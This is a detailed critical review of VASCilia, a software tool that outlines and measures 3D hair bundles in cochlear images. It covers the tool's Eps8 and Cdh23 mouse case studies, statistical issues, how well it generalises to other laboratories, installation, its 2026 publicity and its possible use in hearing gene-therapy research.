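A stereocilium grows at its tip. *The deaf mouse mutant whirler suggests a role for whirlin* explains that its actin filaments all have their fast-growing ends there. EPS8 binds the filaments at the tips, mainly in the tallest row, and helps control their growth. It works in a complex with the motor protein myosin XVa and a third protein, whirlin, which helps the complex assemble and stay together, according to the review *Progress in protecting vestibular hair cells*. EPS8 alone is not enough for normal growth, since *Alternative Splice Forms Influence Functions of Whirlin in Mechanosensory Hair Cell Stereocilia* reports that mice with a whirlin mutation have short stereocilia even though some EPS8 still reaches the tips.

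*A Biophysical Model for the Staircase Geometry of Stereocilia* proposes a reason why the tallest row is affected most. In this model, the complex makes a stereocilium grow faster as it gets taller, which exaggerates small differences between the rows. Without the complex, all the stereocilia grow slowly and end up short, thick and nearly equal in height.

Measurements from real mice look much like this. Zampini, Rüttiger and colleagues (2011), in *Eps8 Regulates Hair Bundle Length and Functional Maturation*, used an electron microscope to measure stereocilia in the inner hair cells of adult mice. The tallest row averaged 4.1 micrometres in normal mice and 1.4 in *Eps8* knockouts. The second row differed much less, averaging 1.5 in normal mice and 1.3 in knockouts, so the step between the two rows was 2.6 micrometres in normal mice and 0.1 in knockouts. The knockouts also had five or six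 rows of stereocilia instead of the usual three or four.

These mice are profoundly deaf. Only three of the 16 knockout ears that Zampini and colleagues tested gave any measurable response to pure tones, and those three responded at levels of 110 to 120 decibels. People with mutations in the same gene are also profoundly deaf, according to *AAV-mediated rescue of Eps8 expression in vivo restores hair-cell function*.

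The short bundles can still produce a signal. When Zampini and colleagues pushed on them with a jet of fluid, the current through the ion channels of inner hair cells was 91% larger than normal, perhaps because the extra rows carry extra channels, so missing channels can't explain the deafness. The researchers found that the inner hair cells also fail to mature into fully working sensory cells. Measuring bundle height can't detect this fault, which is in the cell body.

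*Cdh23* encodes cadherin-23, a protein that forms part of the tip link. Without tip links, sound can't pull the channels open, so even a bundle of normal height would be of little use for hearing.

### Short bundles in five-day-old mice

For the first case study, Kassim and colleagues took one image stack each from the base, middle and apex of six cochleas. Three of the cochleas came from normal five-day-old mice and three from *Eps8* knockouts of the same age. VASCilia measured the inner and outer hair cells separately.

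As expected, bundles were shorter in the knockouts and became taller from base to apex in both groups. The only increase that was not statistically significant was from base to middle in the knockouts' inner hair cells. The test is fairly demanding because the bundles of such young mice are short even without a mutation.

The tests appear to count every bundle as an independent piece of evidence, which exaggerates how much evidence there is. Bundles from the same mouse share its genes and age, and also any accident of dissection or staining. A standard formula estimates how many independent bundles a sample is really worth:

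effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of bundles, m is the number from each mouse, and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between mice. Suppose three mice contribute 40 bundles each and ρ is 0.3. The 120 bundles are then worth about nine independent ones:

120 / (1 + 39 × 0.3) ≈ 9

This hardly matters for the conclusion that *Eps8* knockouts have short bundles, which other researchers had already reached by other methods, but it matters more for new findings. Averages for each mouse would be more informative than a smaller p-value. For example, if the base, middle and apex came in the same predicted order in all six animals, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 6⁶, or 1 in 46,656.

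### Do taller bundles contain more actin?

Kassim and colleagues also added up the phalloidin brightness in each bundle to estimate its actin. The total was lower in the knockouts, which makes sense because their bundles were shorter. In every group, however, bundles became taller and fainter from the base of the cochlea to the apex. Median brightness was highest in normal inner hair cell bundles at the base (0.84) and lowest in knockout outer hair cell bundles at the apex (0.11).

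These numbers do not mean that the brightest group had almost eight times as much actin. Kassim and colleagues rescaled the brightness so that the faintest bundle of all became 0 and the brightest became 1:

scaled brightness = (brightness − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

If the raw values ran from 200 to 1,000, a bundle with a brightness of 600 would score 0.5. The brightest bundle would score 1, twice as high, but would be only 1.67 times as bright. The scaled values therefore show which groups are brighter, but not how many times brighter.

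Kassim and colleagues concluded that a taller bundle does not necessarily contain more actin, and they suggested that the filaments are more densely packed at the base. The way they measured brightness makes this hard to assess. They used mode 2, which cuts every bundle to the depth of the shallowest one and so removes some of the extra actin expected in a taller bundle. Repeating the comparison with all the layers would show how much the result depends on this choice.

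Denser packing isn't the only possible explanation either. Bundles at the base have more stereocilia. In an invented example, a basal bundle has 100 stereocilia averaging 1.5 micrometres, for a total length of 150 micrometres, and an apical one has 70 averaging 2 micrometres, for a total of 140. The shorter bundle would then contain more actin even if both were equally dense. Thickness matters even more, because volume depends on the square of the width. A stereocilium one third as tall as another but 1.73 times as wide has the same volume.

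Kassim and colleagues' side-by-side images show wider bundles at the base, which fits these explanations as well as theirs. Dividing total brightness by volume would help to separate density from size. VASCilia already calculates this average, but Kassim and colleagues report only totals for this comparison.

The age of the mice is another problem. *AAV-mediated rescue of Eps8 expression in vivo restores hair-cell function* reports that hair cells at the base develop two or three days ahead of those at the apex, which is a large gap in a five-day-old mouse. If bundles gain actin as they mature, the base could be brighter only because its cells are older in development, and the difference in brightness might shrink or disappear in adults.

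### The same mutation at 30 days

In a second *Eps8* comparison, Kassim and colleagues measured only inner hair cells from the middle of the cochlea in 30-day-old mice. The 14 normal bundles averaged 3.59 micrometres in height and the 15 knockout bundles 1.22. The shortest normal bundle, at 3.12 micrometres, was about twice as tall as the tallest knockout bundle, at 1.53.

That is a reduction of 66%, the same as in Zampini and colleagues' electron microscope measurements. The normal bundles were somewhat shorter than the ones Zampini and colleagues measured, but those came from the apex, where bundles should be taller. This is the most convincing height result for VASCilia, because the earlier measurements came from a different laboratory and a much sharper microscope. The sample is small, though, and Kassim and colleagues do not say how many mice it came from. At about nine inner hair cells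 per stack, 14 or 15 bundles could come from only two stacks.

They also stained these bundles with an antibody that binds EPS8. This time they divided each bundle's total brightness by that of the brightest bundle, without subtracting a minimum, so the averages can be compared as ratios. The knockout average was 0.094, about 15% of the normal average of 0.616. Knockout mice cannot make EPS8, so the remaining signal presumably comes from background light and antibody that stuck to other things.

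Some of the drop is due to size, because a smaller outline takes in less light. But if size were the only difference, a bundle one third as tall would give roughly one third of the signal, and the knockouts gave less than one sixth. The result shows that VASCilia can measure a second protein inside outlines it drew from phalloidin.

The paper has a labelling error here. Kassim and colleagues give the signal as 0.616 ± 0.059 and 0.094 ± 0.012 and call the ± values standard deviations, which describe how much individual bundles vary. They fit the reported t-value of 8.63 only if they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average:

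t = (0.616 − 0.094) / √(0.059² + 0.012²) ≈ 8.7

If they were standard deviations, t would be about 32.

The rescaling also shows that 0.059 cannot be the standard deviation of the normal bundles. The brightest bundle, which must be a normal one, has a value of exactly 1. If the standard deviation were 0.059, that bundle would be 6.5 standard deviations above the average, but in a sample of 14 no value can be more than about 3.5 away. The true standard deviations must be about 0.22 for the normal bundles and 0.05 for the knockouts. The groups still differ very clearly, but the normal bundles vary almost four times as much as the label implies.

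### Measuring disorder as texture

For the second case study, Kassim and colleagues measured texture, meaning how brightness varies from one pixel to the next, because height is a poor way to find the fault in *Cdh23* mutants. In Krey and colleagues' 2023 study, losing cadherin-23 made neighbouring stereocilia uneven but hardly changed their average length.

Two tiny invented images show how this works. Each number is the grey value of one pixel:

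| Ordered | Scrambled |
|---|---|
| 1 1 4 4 | 1 4 1 1 |
| 1 1 4 4 | 4 4 1 4 |
| 1 1 4 4 | 1 1 4 4 |

Both images contain six 1s and six 4s, so their average brightness is the same. To tell them apart, a program can build a grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table that counts how often each pair of values occurs side by side. Pairing each pixel with the one to its right gives nine pairs per image. Three pairs in the ordered image combine a 1 with a 4, compared with five in the scrambled one. Kassim and colleagues calculated four measures from such tables:

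- Contrast is the average squared difference between the two pixels in a pair. In the ordered image it is (3 × 3²) / 9, or 3, and in the scrambled one (5 × 3²) / 9, or 5.
- Homogeneity is the average of 1 / (1 + difference²), so it is highest when neighbours are equal.
- Energy is the square root of the sum of the squared shares of each kind of pair. It is high when a few kinds of pair make up most of the image.
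- Correlation shows how well the value of one pixel predicts that of its neighbour.

(These are the usual definitions. Some programs also compare pixels in other directions or further apart.)

Kassim and colleagues applied the measures to crops, small images of single bundles. They had 187 crops from control mice, which have one working copy of *Cdh23* and well-organised bundles, and 176 from mutants with none:

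| Measure | Ordered example | Scrambled example | Control bundles | Mutant bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 3.0 | 5.0 | 74.76 | 136.88 |
| Homogeneity | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.1782 | 0.1368 |
| Energy | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.0157 | 0.0147 |
| Correlation | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

All four measures changed in the same direction as in the example. The median contrast rose by 83%, but contrast is a squared quantity, so the typical difference between neighbouring pixels rose from about 9 grey levels to about 12. Energy and correlation barely changed. All four differences had p-values below 0.0001, but with 363 crops counted as independent, even small differences can produce p-values that low.

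Kassim and colleagues also measured texture with local binary patterns, which record whether each of a pixel's neighbours is brighter than the pixel itself. The program sorts these patterns into groups and counts the patterns in each group. Several counts differed between controls and mutants, which suggests that the change in texture did not depend on one particular formula.

Image brightness and noise can also change these numbers, even when the stereocilia are arranged the same way. Multiplying every grey value in an image by 1.35 raises the contrast by about 82%, almost the whole difference between the two groups. It would not change the correlation, though extra noise could lower the correlation slightly. According to the 2024 preprint by Kassim and colleagues, VASCilia evens out local contrast when it opens a stack, which should reduce differences in brightness but can also amplify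 noise in dim images.

The mutant bundles were visibly disorganised, so disorder probably accounts for much of the change. But the measures don't show what is wrong with a bundle, because missing stereocilia, uneven heights and stereocilia that lean apart could all raise the contrast.

### Telling the two groups apart

Kassim and colleagues then trained a random forest, a program that combines the answers of many simple decision trees, to tell mutant from control crops by their texture. They used 290 crops for training and 73 for testing. The program classified 69 of the 73 correctly, or 94.5%, while guessing would get about half right. If the test crops were independent, the true accuracy would probably be between 87% and 98.5%.

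The crops used to train and test the random forest probably weren't independent. Kassim and colleagues kept whole stacks out of the training set for the segmentation network, but for the random forest they report only the numbers of crops, and do not say that they kept crops from the same mouse or stack together. With about 44 bundles per stack, 363 crops could come from as few as nine stacks. A random split would then put crops from almost every stack in both the training set and the test set.

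This could make the task too easy. All the bundles in a stack have the same genotype, so the program could do well by learning to link each stack's brightness or noise to its genotype. A better test would train the program on all the mice except one, test it on the remaining mouse, and repeat this for each mouse. The program might still do well, since the two groups look so different.

That difference also limits what the result can show. In their introduction, Kassim and colleagues present the *Cdh23* analysis as proof that VASCilia can analyse "intermediate and abnormal phenotypes", but it compared only healthy-looking bundles with badly disorganised ones, which people can tell apart without software. Texture would be more useful for ranking bundles with mild or partial damage, where two people might disagree, but the case study had no such group.

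### The cadherin-23 antibody

Kassim and colleagues also stained seven-day-old mice with an antibody against cadherin-23. The images came from the middle of the cochlea, with six datasets from controls and seven from mutants. The table gives the average signal, with the number of bundles in brackets:

| Bundles | Control | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Inner hair cells | 0.621 (24) | 0.352 (34) |
| Outer hair cells | 0.417 (52) | 0.137 (78) |
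| All | 0.482 (76) | 0.202 (112) |

Both types of hair cell had a lower signal in the mutants, so the overall difference doesn't come from one group having more cells of one type. But the mutants' inner hair cells were still almost as bright as the controls' outer hair cells. As the mutants have no working cadherin-23, much of this light must come from something else, such as background, antibody bound to other proteins, or a defective form of cadherin-23.

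It is unclear how much signal the mutants kept. In the main text, Kassim and colleagues say they rescaled the values from the faintest bundle to the brightest, but in the figure caption they say they divided by the maximum. If they divided by the maximum, the mutants would have 42% of the controls' signal, but if they rescaled from faintest to brightest, the percentage can't be worked out from the averages.

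Kassim and colleagues say the result is consistent with cadherin-23 being needed to keep stereocilia organised and their actin intact. That is probably true, but this experiment adds little support for it because it measured the amount of antibody signal, which should fall in these mutants whatever effect cadherin-23 has on actin.

### From "novel biological findings" to case studies

The first preprint, from June 2024, contained neither case study. Kassim and colleagues added both in the revised preprint of September 2025 and featured them prominently in the abstract. They wrote that the *Eps8* experiment had revealed "that total actin content does not necessarily scale with bundle height", and they called this and the *Cdh23* texture results "novel biological findings".

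In the abstract of the paper published in January 2026, Kassim and colleagues call the same two experiments "case studies" and leave out the actin result. They also specify that they trained the models on mouse data. In a figure caption, they now caution that the brightness gradient at five days may not hold at other ages, which they did not examine. The height and brightness results for five-day-old mice and the texture results are the same in both versions. The 30-day *Eps8* comparison and both antibody experiments are new.

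Kassim and colleagues kept part of the actin conclusion. In the discussion sections of both versions, they state that actin, as measured with phalloidin, does not necessarily increase with height in five-day-old normal and *Eps8* knockout mice. This is narrower than the claim in the 2025 abstract, which did not mention that phalloidin brightness was the measure.

Kassim and colleagues do not explain why they changed the wording, but "case studies" is the more accurate description. Zampini and colleagues had already reported the short bundles of *Eps8* knockouts in 2011, and the disorder in *Cdh23* mutants was expected. Only the actin gradient could have counted as a discovery, and the new antibody experiments do not test it. They measured other proteins, and only in the middle of the cochlea, so they cannot show a gradient. Testing it would require repeating the phalloidin measurements from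 base to apex in adult mice and including every layer of each bundle.

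## Whether it works on other laboratories' images

The F1 and IoU scores for VASCilia's outlines all come from tissue that Manor's laboratory prepared and imaged. Kassim and colleagues also ran the software on mouse tissue from two other laboratories and on human tissue, but published those outlines only as screenshots. The screenshots show that the software can draw plausible outlines on such images, but not how many bundles it missed or how accurate the outlines were.

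### Why a model can fail on new images

The segmentation network that produced the published scores was trained only on images of five-day-old mice of one strain, C57BL/6J, taken with one stain and one type of microscope. Its filters fit the patterns in those images, including some that depend more on the microscope than on the hair bundles. If another laboratory's images look different, the network may miss bundles or misplace their edges.

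Pixel size is a simple example. The filters work on pixels, not micrometres, and a bundle 5 micrometres wide covers about 116 pixels in Manor's images. Indzhykulian's laboratory used 288-nanometre pixels for some of its cell-counting images, where the same bundle would cover only 17. A network trained only on large Vs might not recognise the smaller one, though a person would.

The distance between layers matters too. An upright outer hair cell bundle from a five-day-old mouse spans about five of Manor's layers, which are 110 nanometres apart. If the layers were 250 nanometres apart, it would span only two or three, so missing it in one layer would remove a third to a half of its measured depth. The outlines would also be harder to link, because with 38-nanometre pixels, a bundle leaning at 45 degrees would shift six or seven pixels sideways from one layer to the next.

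Buswinka and colleagues point out that hair cells can look dramatically different depending on species, age and disease, and that laboratories also prepare, stain and image the tissue differently. They warn that even models trained on many types of cell may fail on unfamiliar data.

### The outside tests

The table compares the outside images with Manor's:

| Images | Stain for the bundles | Microscope | Pixel width | Layer spacing |
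|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manor's mice | Phalloidin | Zeiss 880 Airyscan | 43 nm | 110 nm |
| Lab A's mice | Phalloidin | Leica SP8 or Olympus FV1000 | Varied | Not reported |
| Lab B's mice | Espin antibody | Leica SP8 | 38 nm | 250 nm |
| Human tissue | Probably espin antibody | Leica SP8 | 38 nm | 217 nm |

Lab A's stacks provide the clearest test. Kassim and colleagues ran the segmentation model on them without further training on Lab A's images (fine-tuning). The stacks varied in mouse age, lighting, number of cells and image size. The team reports that segmentation and all later steps succeeded, but does not define success. Lab A also used phalloidin, so the test covers new microscopes and a different tissue preparation, but not a new stain.

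Lab A is probably the laboratory of Artur Indzhykulian, one of the paper's authors. The tissue came from Mass Eye and Ear, where he works, and Kassim and colleagues list his images on the PyPI page as one of two outside tests. If so, people involved in the project supplied the images and chose which results to show, though this doesn't make the images any easier to outline.

Lab B's images should be harder for VASCilia. The laboratory exposed five-week-old mice to noise at 118 decibels for two hours and collected the tissue three weeks later, so the images show adult tissue that may have noise damage. The laboratory stained it with an antibody against espin, a protein that ties actin filaments together in stereocilia, instead of phalloidin. The images also have wider gaps between layers.

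If the software misses damaged bundles more often than healthy ones, it can understate the damage. Suppose a stack has 40 healthy bundles averaging 3.5 micrometres and 10 damaged ones averaging 2.0. The true average is 3.2, or 0.3 below normal. If the software finds all the healthy bundles but only two of the damaged ones, the average becomes 3.43, only 0.07 below normal. Screenshots can't rule this out, but a count of missed bundles, separated into healthy and damaged, would show whether it happens.

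Only the human images come from another species. In their 2024 preprint, Kassim and colleagues describe human tissue from an earlier study of age-related damage to stereocilia, with an espin antibody marking the bundles. A typical image in that study showed about 13 inner and 39 outer hair cells, so outlining the bundles by hand in even a few stacks would have provided well over a hundred for a test.

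The *Pcdh15* mutants are the only outside dataset with published measurements, and those measurements cover only the bundle angle. The angle depends mainly on the ends of the two arms, so an outline could give the right angle even if it cut off the tip and made the bundle too short.

The developers ran the software in all these tests, so the results don't show whether another laboratory could install it and get equally good outlines without their help.

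### What the released model trained on

Users download a different segmentation model from the one whose scores were published. Kassim and colleagues trained the downloadable model on 77 stacks: all 45 from five-day-old mice, 10 from 21-day-old mice and 22 from Charles Liberman's laboratory. The stacks contain 901 flat images with 29,963 outlines.

The 45 stacks include the ten that the team used for testing, so it can no longer use those ten to score the new model fairly. The new model has no published accuracy score, but it is probably at least as good as the earlier one on Manor's images, because more training data usually helps.

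Kassim and colleagues identify Lab B as the Liberman laboratory in their account of how they trained the focus network, but not where they describe the Lab B test. The paper doesn't specify which model produced the Lab B screenshots, so it is unclear whether they are independent evidence. If it was the earlier model, which was trained only on Manor's mice, the screenshots show outlines on tissue with a stain that wasn't in its training data. If it was the released model, they show either new stacks from a laboratory whose images were used in training or the training images themselves. The team states that it did no fine-tuning for Lab A but makes no such statement for Lab B.

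The human stacks also came from Lab B. According to Kassim and colleagues, the training set contained no human stacks, so the model had not been trained on the species, although it had been trained on images from the laboratory. There is some doubt about this, because the only Liberman tissue described in their 2024 preprint is human, and the preprint already lists the same 22 stacks in the training set. They also write in the published paper that adding the 21-day-old mice and the Liberman stacks helped the focus network generalise across "species", an odd word if all the added stacks came from mice. The explicit statement in the later paper is probably right, but a list of the 22 stacks would settle the question.

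Other researchers can't fully reproduce the released model from the public data. The collection that Kassim and colleagues describe in their 2025 preprint contains the outlines from the 55 Manor stacks but not from the 22 Liberman stacks.

### A first step towards a foundation model

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that others can use directly or adapt to many tasks. Kassim and colleagues call the released model a "first trial" in developing one for cochlea research. They hope it will work on other laboratories' images without fine-tuning, and they invite those laboratories to contribute data.

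The term is generous for the current model, which was trained on stacks from two laboratories and, as far as the paper states, one species, and which finds only one type of object. It makes more sense as a plan, because adding images from more laboratories is the obvious way to make the model less dependent on Manor's microscope. But the plan had made little progress by publication. The January 2026 paper has the same numbers of stacks, images and outlines as the June 2024 preprint.

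UC San Diego reports that the researchers also hope for a comprehensive atlas of hair cell images. Hearing researchers have shown that they are willing to share images, since 18 groups or pairs of groups contributed to the multi-species collection by Indzhykulian's laboratory. But an atlas of bundles would need 3D outlines instead of boxes, and outlines take much longer to draw.

A shared dataset would also need written rules for outlining hair bundles. Otherwise, if laboratories disagree about where a bundle ends, the measured heights will depend partly on who contributed the most data. Each stack would need a record of the animal's age, the place along the cochlea, the stain and the voxel size. Some laboratories' images should stay out of training altogether, so that researchers can test new models on them.

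According to Buswinka and colleagues, Indzhykulian's laboratory prepared mouse cochleas for the multi-species collection and shipped them to Jonathan Bird's laboratory in Florida, which imaged them with a different kind of confocal microscope. A test could use the same arrangement but have both laboratories image the same cells. Any difference in a model's accuracy would then come from the imaging and not from the animals or the staining.

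### The limits that the developers acknowledge

Kassim and colleagues warn that segmentation may get worse, and bias every later measurement, in several situations:

- hair cells from the balance organs of the inner ear
- different stains or microscopes
- images that someone has sharpened or denoised with software
- very dim or noisy images

Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that users can apply VASCilia directly to datasets "ranging from mice to humans", which fits badly with these warnings. The human stacks were imaged with a different microscope and probably a different stain, and Lab B had sharpened them with a program called Lightning. By the paper's list, they are among the images most likely to cause trouble. Until someone measures VASCilia's accuracy on human tissue, the warnings are a better guide than that claim.

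The software also can't separate the individual stereocilia in a bundle, so it can't count them or measure each row, which was how Krey and colleagues found the uneven stereocilia in mice without tip links. Kassim and colleagues expect that separating them would require much sharper images and new hand-drawn labels. For the images, they suggest STED microscopy, which uses a second laser to shrink the glowing spot, or expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue in a gel before imaging.

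### Fine-tuning

For unfamiliar images, the developers recommend fine-tuning on a small set of labelled stacks. VASCilia has a training section for this, so users don't have to write any code. In their 2024 preprint, Kassim and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The user runs the existing model on a new stack and copies its outlines into an editable layer.
2. The user corrects the outlines and adds any missing bundles.
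3. The plugin removes pixels where two outlines overlap, and keeps only the largest piece if separate pieces have the same number.
4. The plugin moves the images and outlines to a training folder and checks that every image has a matching set of outlines.
5. The user starts the training and then selects the new model in the settings file.

Correcting existing outlines is much faster than drawing them from scratch, but it can preserve the model's mistakes. A user will notice a missing bundle more easily than an edge that is consistently two pixels too far out. If the misplaced edge stays in the training data, the new model will repeat the error. Drawing a few bundles without looking at the model's outlines would help reveal such errors.

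The plugin checks for training and validation folders but not for a separate test set, so users have to set aside some stacks to test whether fine-tuning has helped. Kassim and colleagues don't report a comparison of accuracy before and after fine-tuning, or show how many stacks fine-tuning needs.

The training section changes only the segmentation network, which is a problem for balance organs because their hair cells don't form one inner and three outer rows. Even with perfect outlines, the row labels and the base, middle and apex labels would be meaningless, and the height calculation might fail on bundles that don't form a V.

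### Installing and running it

VASCilia is free, but it needs a powerful computer. UCSD Manor Lab's *Installation* lists 64-bit Windows 10 or 11, at least 32 gigabytes of memory, and an Nvidia GeForce RTX 4070 Ti or better graphics card with at least 12 gigabytes of video memory. The developers used a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory and an RTX 4080.

The segmentation program runs on Linux because its software library, Detectron2, does not officially support Windows, so Windows users have to install the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs inside Windows. When they press the segmentation button, the plugin starts the Linux program in the background. The guide gives no instructions for Macs or for computers that run only Linux.

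Installing VASCilia takes six steps. Users install WSL, download the trained models and a sample stack, create a Python environment, install the plugin, enter their folder locations in a settings file, and restart Napari. Kassim and colleagues call the software easy to install, which is true for someone used to Python. Biologists who have only used Fiji may need help, and the UCSD Manor Lab advises users who have trouble with WSL to ask their IT department.

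The instructions also call for old software, including Ubuntu 20.04 and a 2022 version of the PyTorch library. This doesn't affect accuracy, but installation could become harder as computers change unless the laboratory keeps updating the plugin.

The plugin opens Zeiss and Leica image files and normally reads the voxel size from them. If the size is missing, the user has to type it in, and a mistake changes the measured heights. Suppose the base and tip of a bundle are 1 micrometre apart sideways and eight layers apart in depth. With the correct layer spacing of 0.25 micrometres, the plugin calculates a height of 2.24 micrometres. If the user enters Manor's spacing of 0.11 micrometres instead, the plugin calculates 1.33 micrometres.

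Users can also enlarge images under about 900 pixels on the long side or shrink those over about 2,500. These limits are only a rough guide, because an image 2,000 pixels wide could show 86 micrometres of tissue or 576, depending on the microscope. The size of the bundles in pixels is what matters for the network, and users can judge it by comparing their images with the sample stack.

### Batch runs and saved sessions

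According to the release notes copied by Safety CLI, VASCilia's batch processing uses a tracking method called SORT to link the outlines from layer to layer. SORT usually predicts where each object will move next and then matches boxes to the predictions. In their paper, Kassim and colleagues describe a simpler rule based on shared pixels and do not mention SORT, so it is unclear whether the published scores apply to batch runs. Running the ten test stacks with both methods would show whether the choice affects the scores.

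The plugin also saves each analysis in a pickle file, a Python format that stores the program's variables. A colleague can open it later and see the outlines, points and labels on the original images. This is one of VASCilia's most useful features for research, because a reviewer can check a surprising height against the bundle itself. But pickle files can run hidden code when opened, so researchers should accept them only from people they trust.

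Version 1.3.0 also added support for a third colour channel. The segmentation model may have changed less than the plugin around it, because the model's folder is named "stereocilia_v7" both on the PyPI page for version 1.1.0 and in the later installation guide.

### A specialised tool or a general one

Laboratories could also try a general segmentation model, such as Cellpose-SAM or micro-SAM. Both build on Segment Anything, which Meta trained on over a billion outlines in photographs. Their developers then trained them on microscope images. Kassim and colleagues did not compare VASCilia with either. CochleaNet, the 2025 program by Roos and colleagues, doesn't outline bundles, so it is not a direct alternative.

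The main argument for a general model is that a network trained on images from many microscopes may work better on images from a new microscope than a network trained on 77 stacks from two laboratories. General tools also have more users, who can find faults and help maintain the software.

In phalloidin-stained tissue, the junctions form a bright ring around each cell. A general model might outline the whole ring, which looks more like a typical cell than the V-shaped hair bundle inside it. VASCilia's network has learned to exclude the ring. The plugin also turns the outlines into heights, angles and row labels. With a general model, the user would have to do most of that work.

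Laboratories may be able to combine VASCilia's measuring tools with a general model. The measurements need only a numbered 3D outline for each bundle, and the code is public, so a programmer could give it outlines from another model. Because the image stacks are also public, researchers could compare the models fairly. They could fine-tune a general model on the same 30 training stacks, score it on the same ten test stacks, and then test both models on hand-labelled images from a laboratory that contributed to neither. If the general model did as well on Manor's images and better on the new ones, there would be little reason to keep a specialised network for the outlines, though the measuring tools would still be useful.

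## The publicity of 2026 and what the tool can do for treating hearing loss

PLOS Biology published the VASCilia paper on 20 January 2026, and UC San Diego publicised it with an announcement about "unprecedented 3D views" of sensory cells. NSF released *VASCilia*, an episode of the podcast Discovery Files, at the start of June and posted a notice on its website on 3 June. In the two-sentence description it used for both, NSF credits Kassim with a tool that "allows unparalleled insights into the hair cells that allow us to hear", and suggests that advances in AI could substantially affect the lives of Americans with hearing loss.

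The phrase "unparalleled insights" also appears in the subheading of UC San Diego's announcement, so NSF probably borrowed it rather than making its own assessment. The phrase suits the number of bundles VASCilia can measure better than the detail it provides. Krey and colleagues had already measured single stereocilia in 2023, and electron microscopes show tip links, which VASCilia can't detect. The microscope produces the "previously unseen 3D views" that the university credits to the tool, and the software adds the outlines and measurements.

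NSF was one of several funders. UC San Diego also lists the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders and two family foundations, as well as separate support for the microscopy. NSF's money came from award 2014862 in its NeuroNex programme, which was about how brain circuits produce behaviour, according to NSF's *Next Generation Networks for Neuroscience (NeuroNex)*.

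The award is very probably the $17.5 million grant described in UT Austin News' *International Project to Delve Into the Mysteries of Brain Connections* (2020), which names Manor, then at the Salk Institute, as a collaborator. Kristen Harris of the University of Texas at Austin led the project, which studied the strength of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Its plans included a new kind of electron microscopy and public image-analysis tools. The announcement doesn't mention hearing. VASCilia looks like a by-product of a grant for measuring tiny structures in the brain, which is a common origin for research software.

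### Why it cannot examine a patient

VASCilia needs tissue that has been removed, fixed, dissected and stained, so it can't examine the ear of a living person or track changes in a living mouse. Researchers can measure each cochlea at only one age, so they have to compare treated ears with other ears rather than with the same ears before treatment.

Doctors rely on indirect tests instead. Liang (2026) describes three in *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, a review for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Otoacoustic emissions are faint sounds from the ear that show whether the outer hair cells work. Pure tone audiometry finds the quietest tones a person can hear. The auditory brainstem response (ABR) shows whether signals from the ear travel along the auditory nerve.

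VASCilia could help patients without being used on their ears, because researchers can also measure emissions and the ABR in mice. A laboratory can treat deaf mice, test their hearing, then dissect the same ears and measure the bundles with VASCilia. If a certain kind of bundle repair goes with better hearing, developers can choose the virus, dose and age of treatment that produce it when they design a therapy.

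### Replacing *Eps8*

Manor's laboratory took part in such an experiment before VASCilia existed. In *AAV-mediated rescue of Eps8 expression in vivo restores hair-cell function*, Jeng, Carlton and colleagues tried to treat *Eps8* knockout mice, whose bundles stay short. They put a working copy of the gene into an adeno-associated virus (AAV), which laboratories use to carry genes into cells. They injected a microlitre of the virus into mice one or two days old, through the round window, a membrane-covered opening in the cochlea.

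The virus reached about 94% of the inner hair cells near the apex and 44% of the outer ones. Three weeks later, some bundles looked normal, some mixed short and long stereocilia, and others had hardly changed. Only about a fifth of the inner hair cells near the apex had recovered fully, with three even rows of stereocilia. Those cells also developed adult ion channels and released transmitter normally.

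The mice remained deaf. Jeng and colleagues suggest this was because too few cells recovered, but they also found another fault in the outer hair cells. The tallest stereocilia of these cells normally attach to the tectorial membrane, a sheet of gel above them, and leave imprints in it. The membranes of the treated mice had no imprints, even though some of the outer bundles looked nearly normal and would have counted as successes by VASCilia's measurements.

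Jeng and colleagues measured bundle height by hand in Fiji, using 15 cochleas. They measured only inner hair cells, because their stereocilia were easier to measure, and among the treated cells, chose those with visible EPS8 at the tips of the stereocilia. The bundles of these treated cells were about as tall as normal ones. Selecting cells this way was sensible for finding out what the protein does once it reaches the tips, but it left out the cells in which the treatment failed.

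Measuring every bundle would show how the whole ear responded to a treatment, which the average height alone would not. If a fifth of the bundles grew to a normal 4.1 micrometres and the rest stayed at 1.4, the average would be 1.94. A treatment that lengthened every bundle to 1.94 micrometres would give the same average without producing a single normal bundle.

Small samples are also unreliable when only some cells recover. If 20% of cells recover, a random sample of ten has about an 11% chance of containing no recovered cells and a 12% chance of containing four or more. A sample of several hundred cells would usually give an estimate within a few percentage points of the true share.

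Kassim says in the university's announcement that the software can do in minutes what would take "years of manual analysis". "Years" is about right for a study of 15 cochleas with 2,500 bundles each. Measuring them by hand at 5.5 minutes per bundle would take more than 3,400 hours, or almost two working years. "Minutes" is less realistic, because someone would first have to image roughly 850 stacks, at about 44 bundles per stack.

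Height would still be an incomplete measure of recovery. VASCilia takes the highest point of the outline as the tip, so one long stereocilium could make a mostly immature bundle look recovered. After treating adult mice, Jeng and colleagues saw bundles in which a few stereocilia had grown but most had stayed short. Researchers would need to check the rows by eye or find another measure that separates these bundles from fully recovered ones.

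Kassim and colleagues had already run VASCilia on hair bundles from virus-treated *Eps8* knockouts, but they did so to check the height measurements, not to assess the therapy.

### A shortened gene for the tip link

Ivanchenko, Hathaway and colleagues reported more success with hearing in *Mini-PCDH15 gene therapy rescues hearing in a mouse model of Usher syndrome* (2023). They targeted *PCDH15*, the gene for the lower part of the tip link. People without a working copy can have Usher syndrome type 1F, which causes deafness and poor balance from birth and gradual blindness later.

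The coding part of the gene is about 5,300 DNA letters long, and an AAV holds only about 5,000, including the sequences that switch the gene on. The protein's outer part is a chain of 11 similar segments, so the researchers designed eight shorter versions with three to five segments missing. Three were small enough for the virus, and the researchers tested these in mice that lose *Pcdh15* only after their bundles have formed, which made it easier to see whether each version could do the protein's job.

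Version 4 worked best. Deaf mice treated with it responded to clicks at 57 decibels on average, compared with 51 for mice with normal hearing, while untreated deaf mice did not respond at all. Version 8 had no effect. Version 7 helped the deaf mice slightly but damaged the hearing of normal mice.

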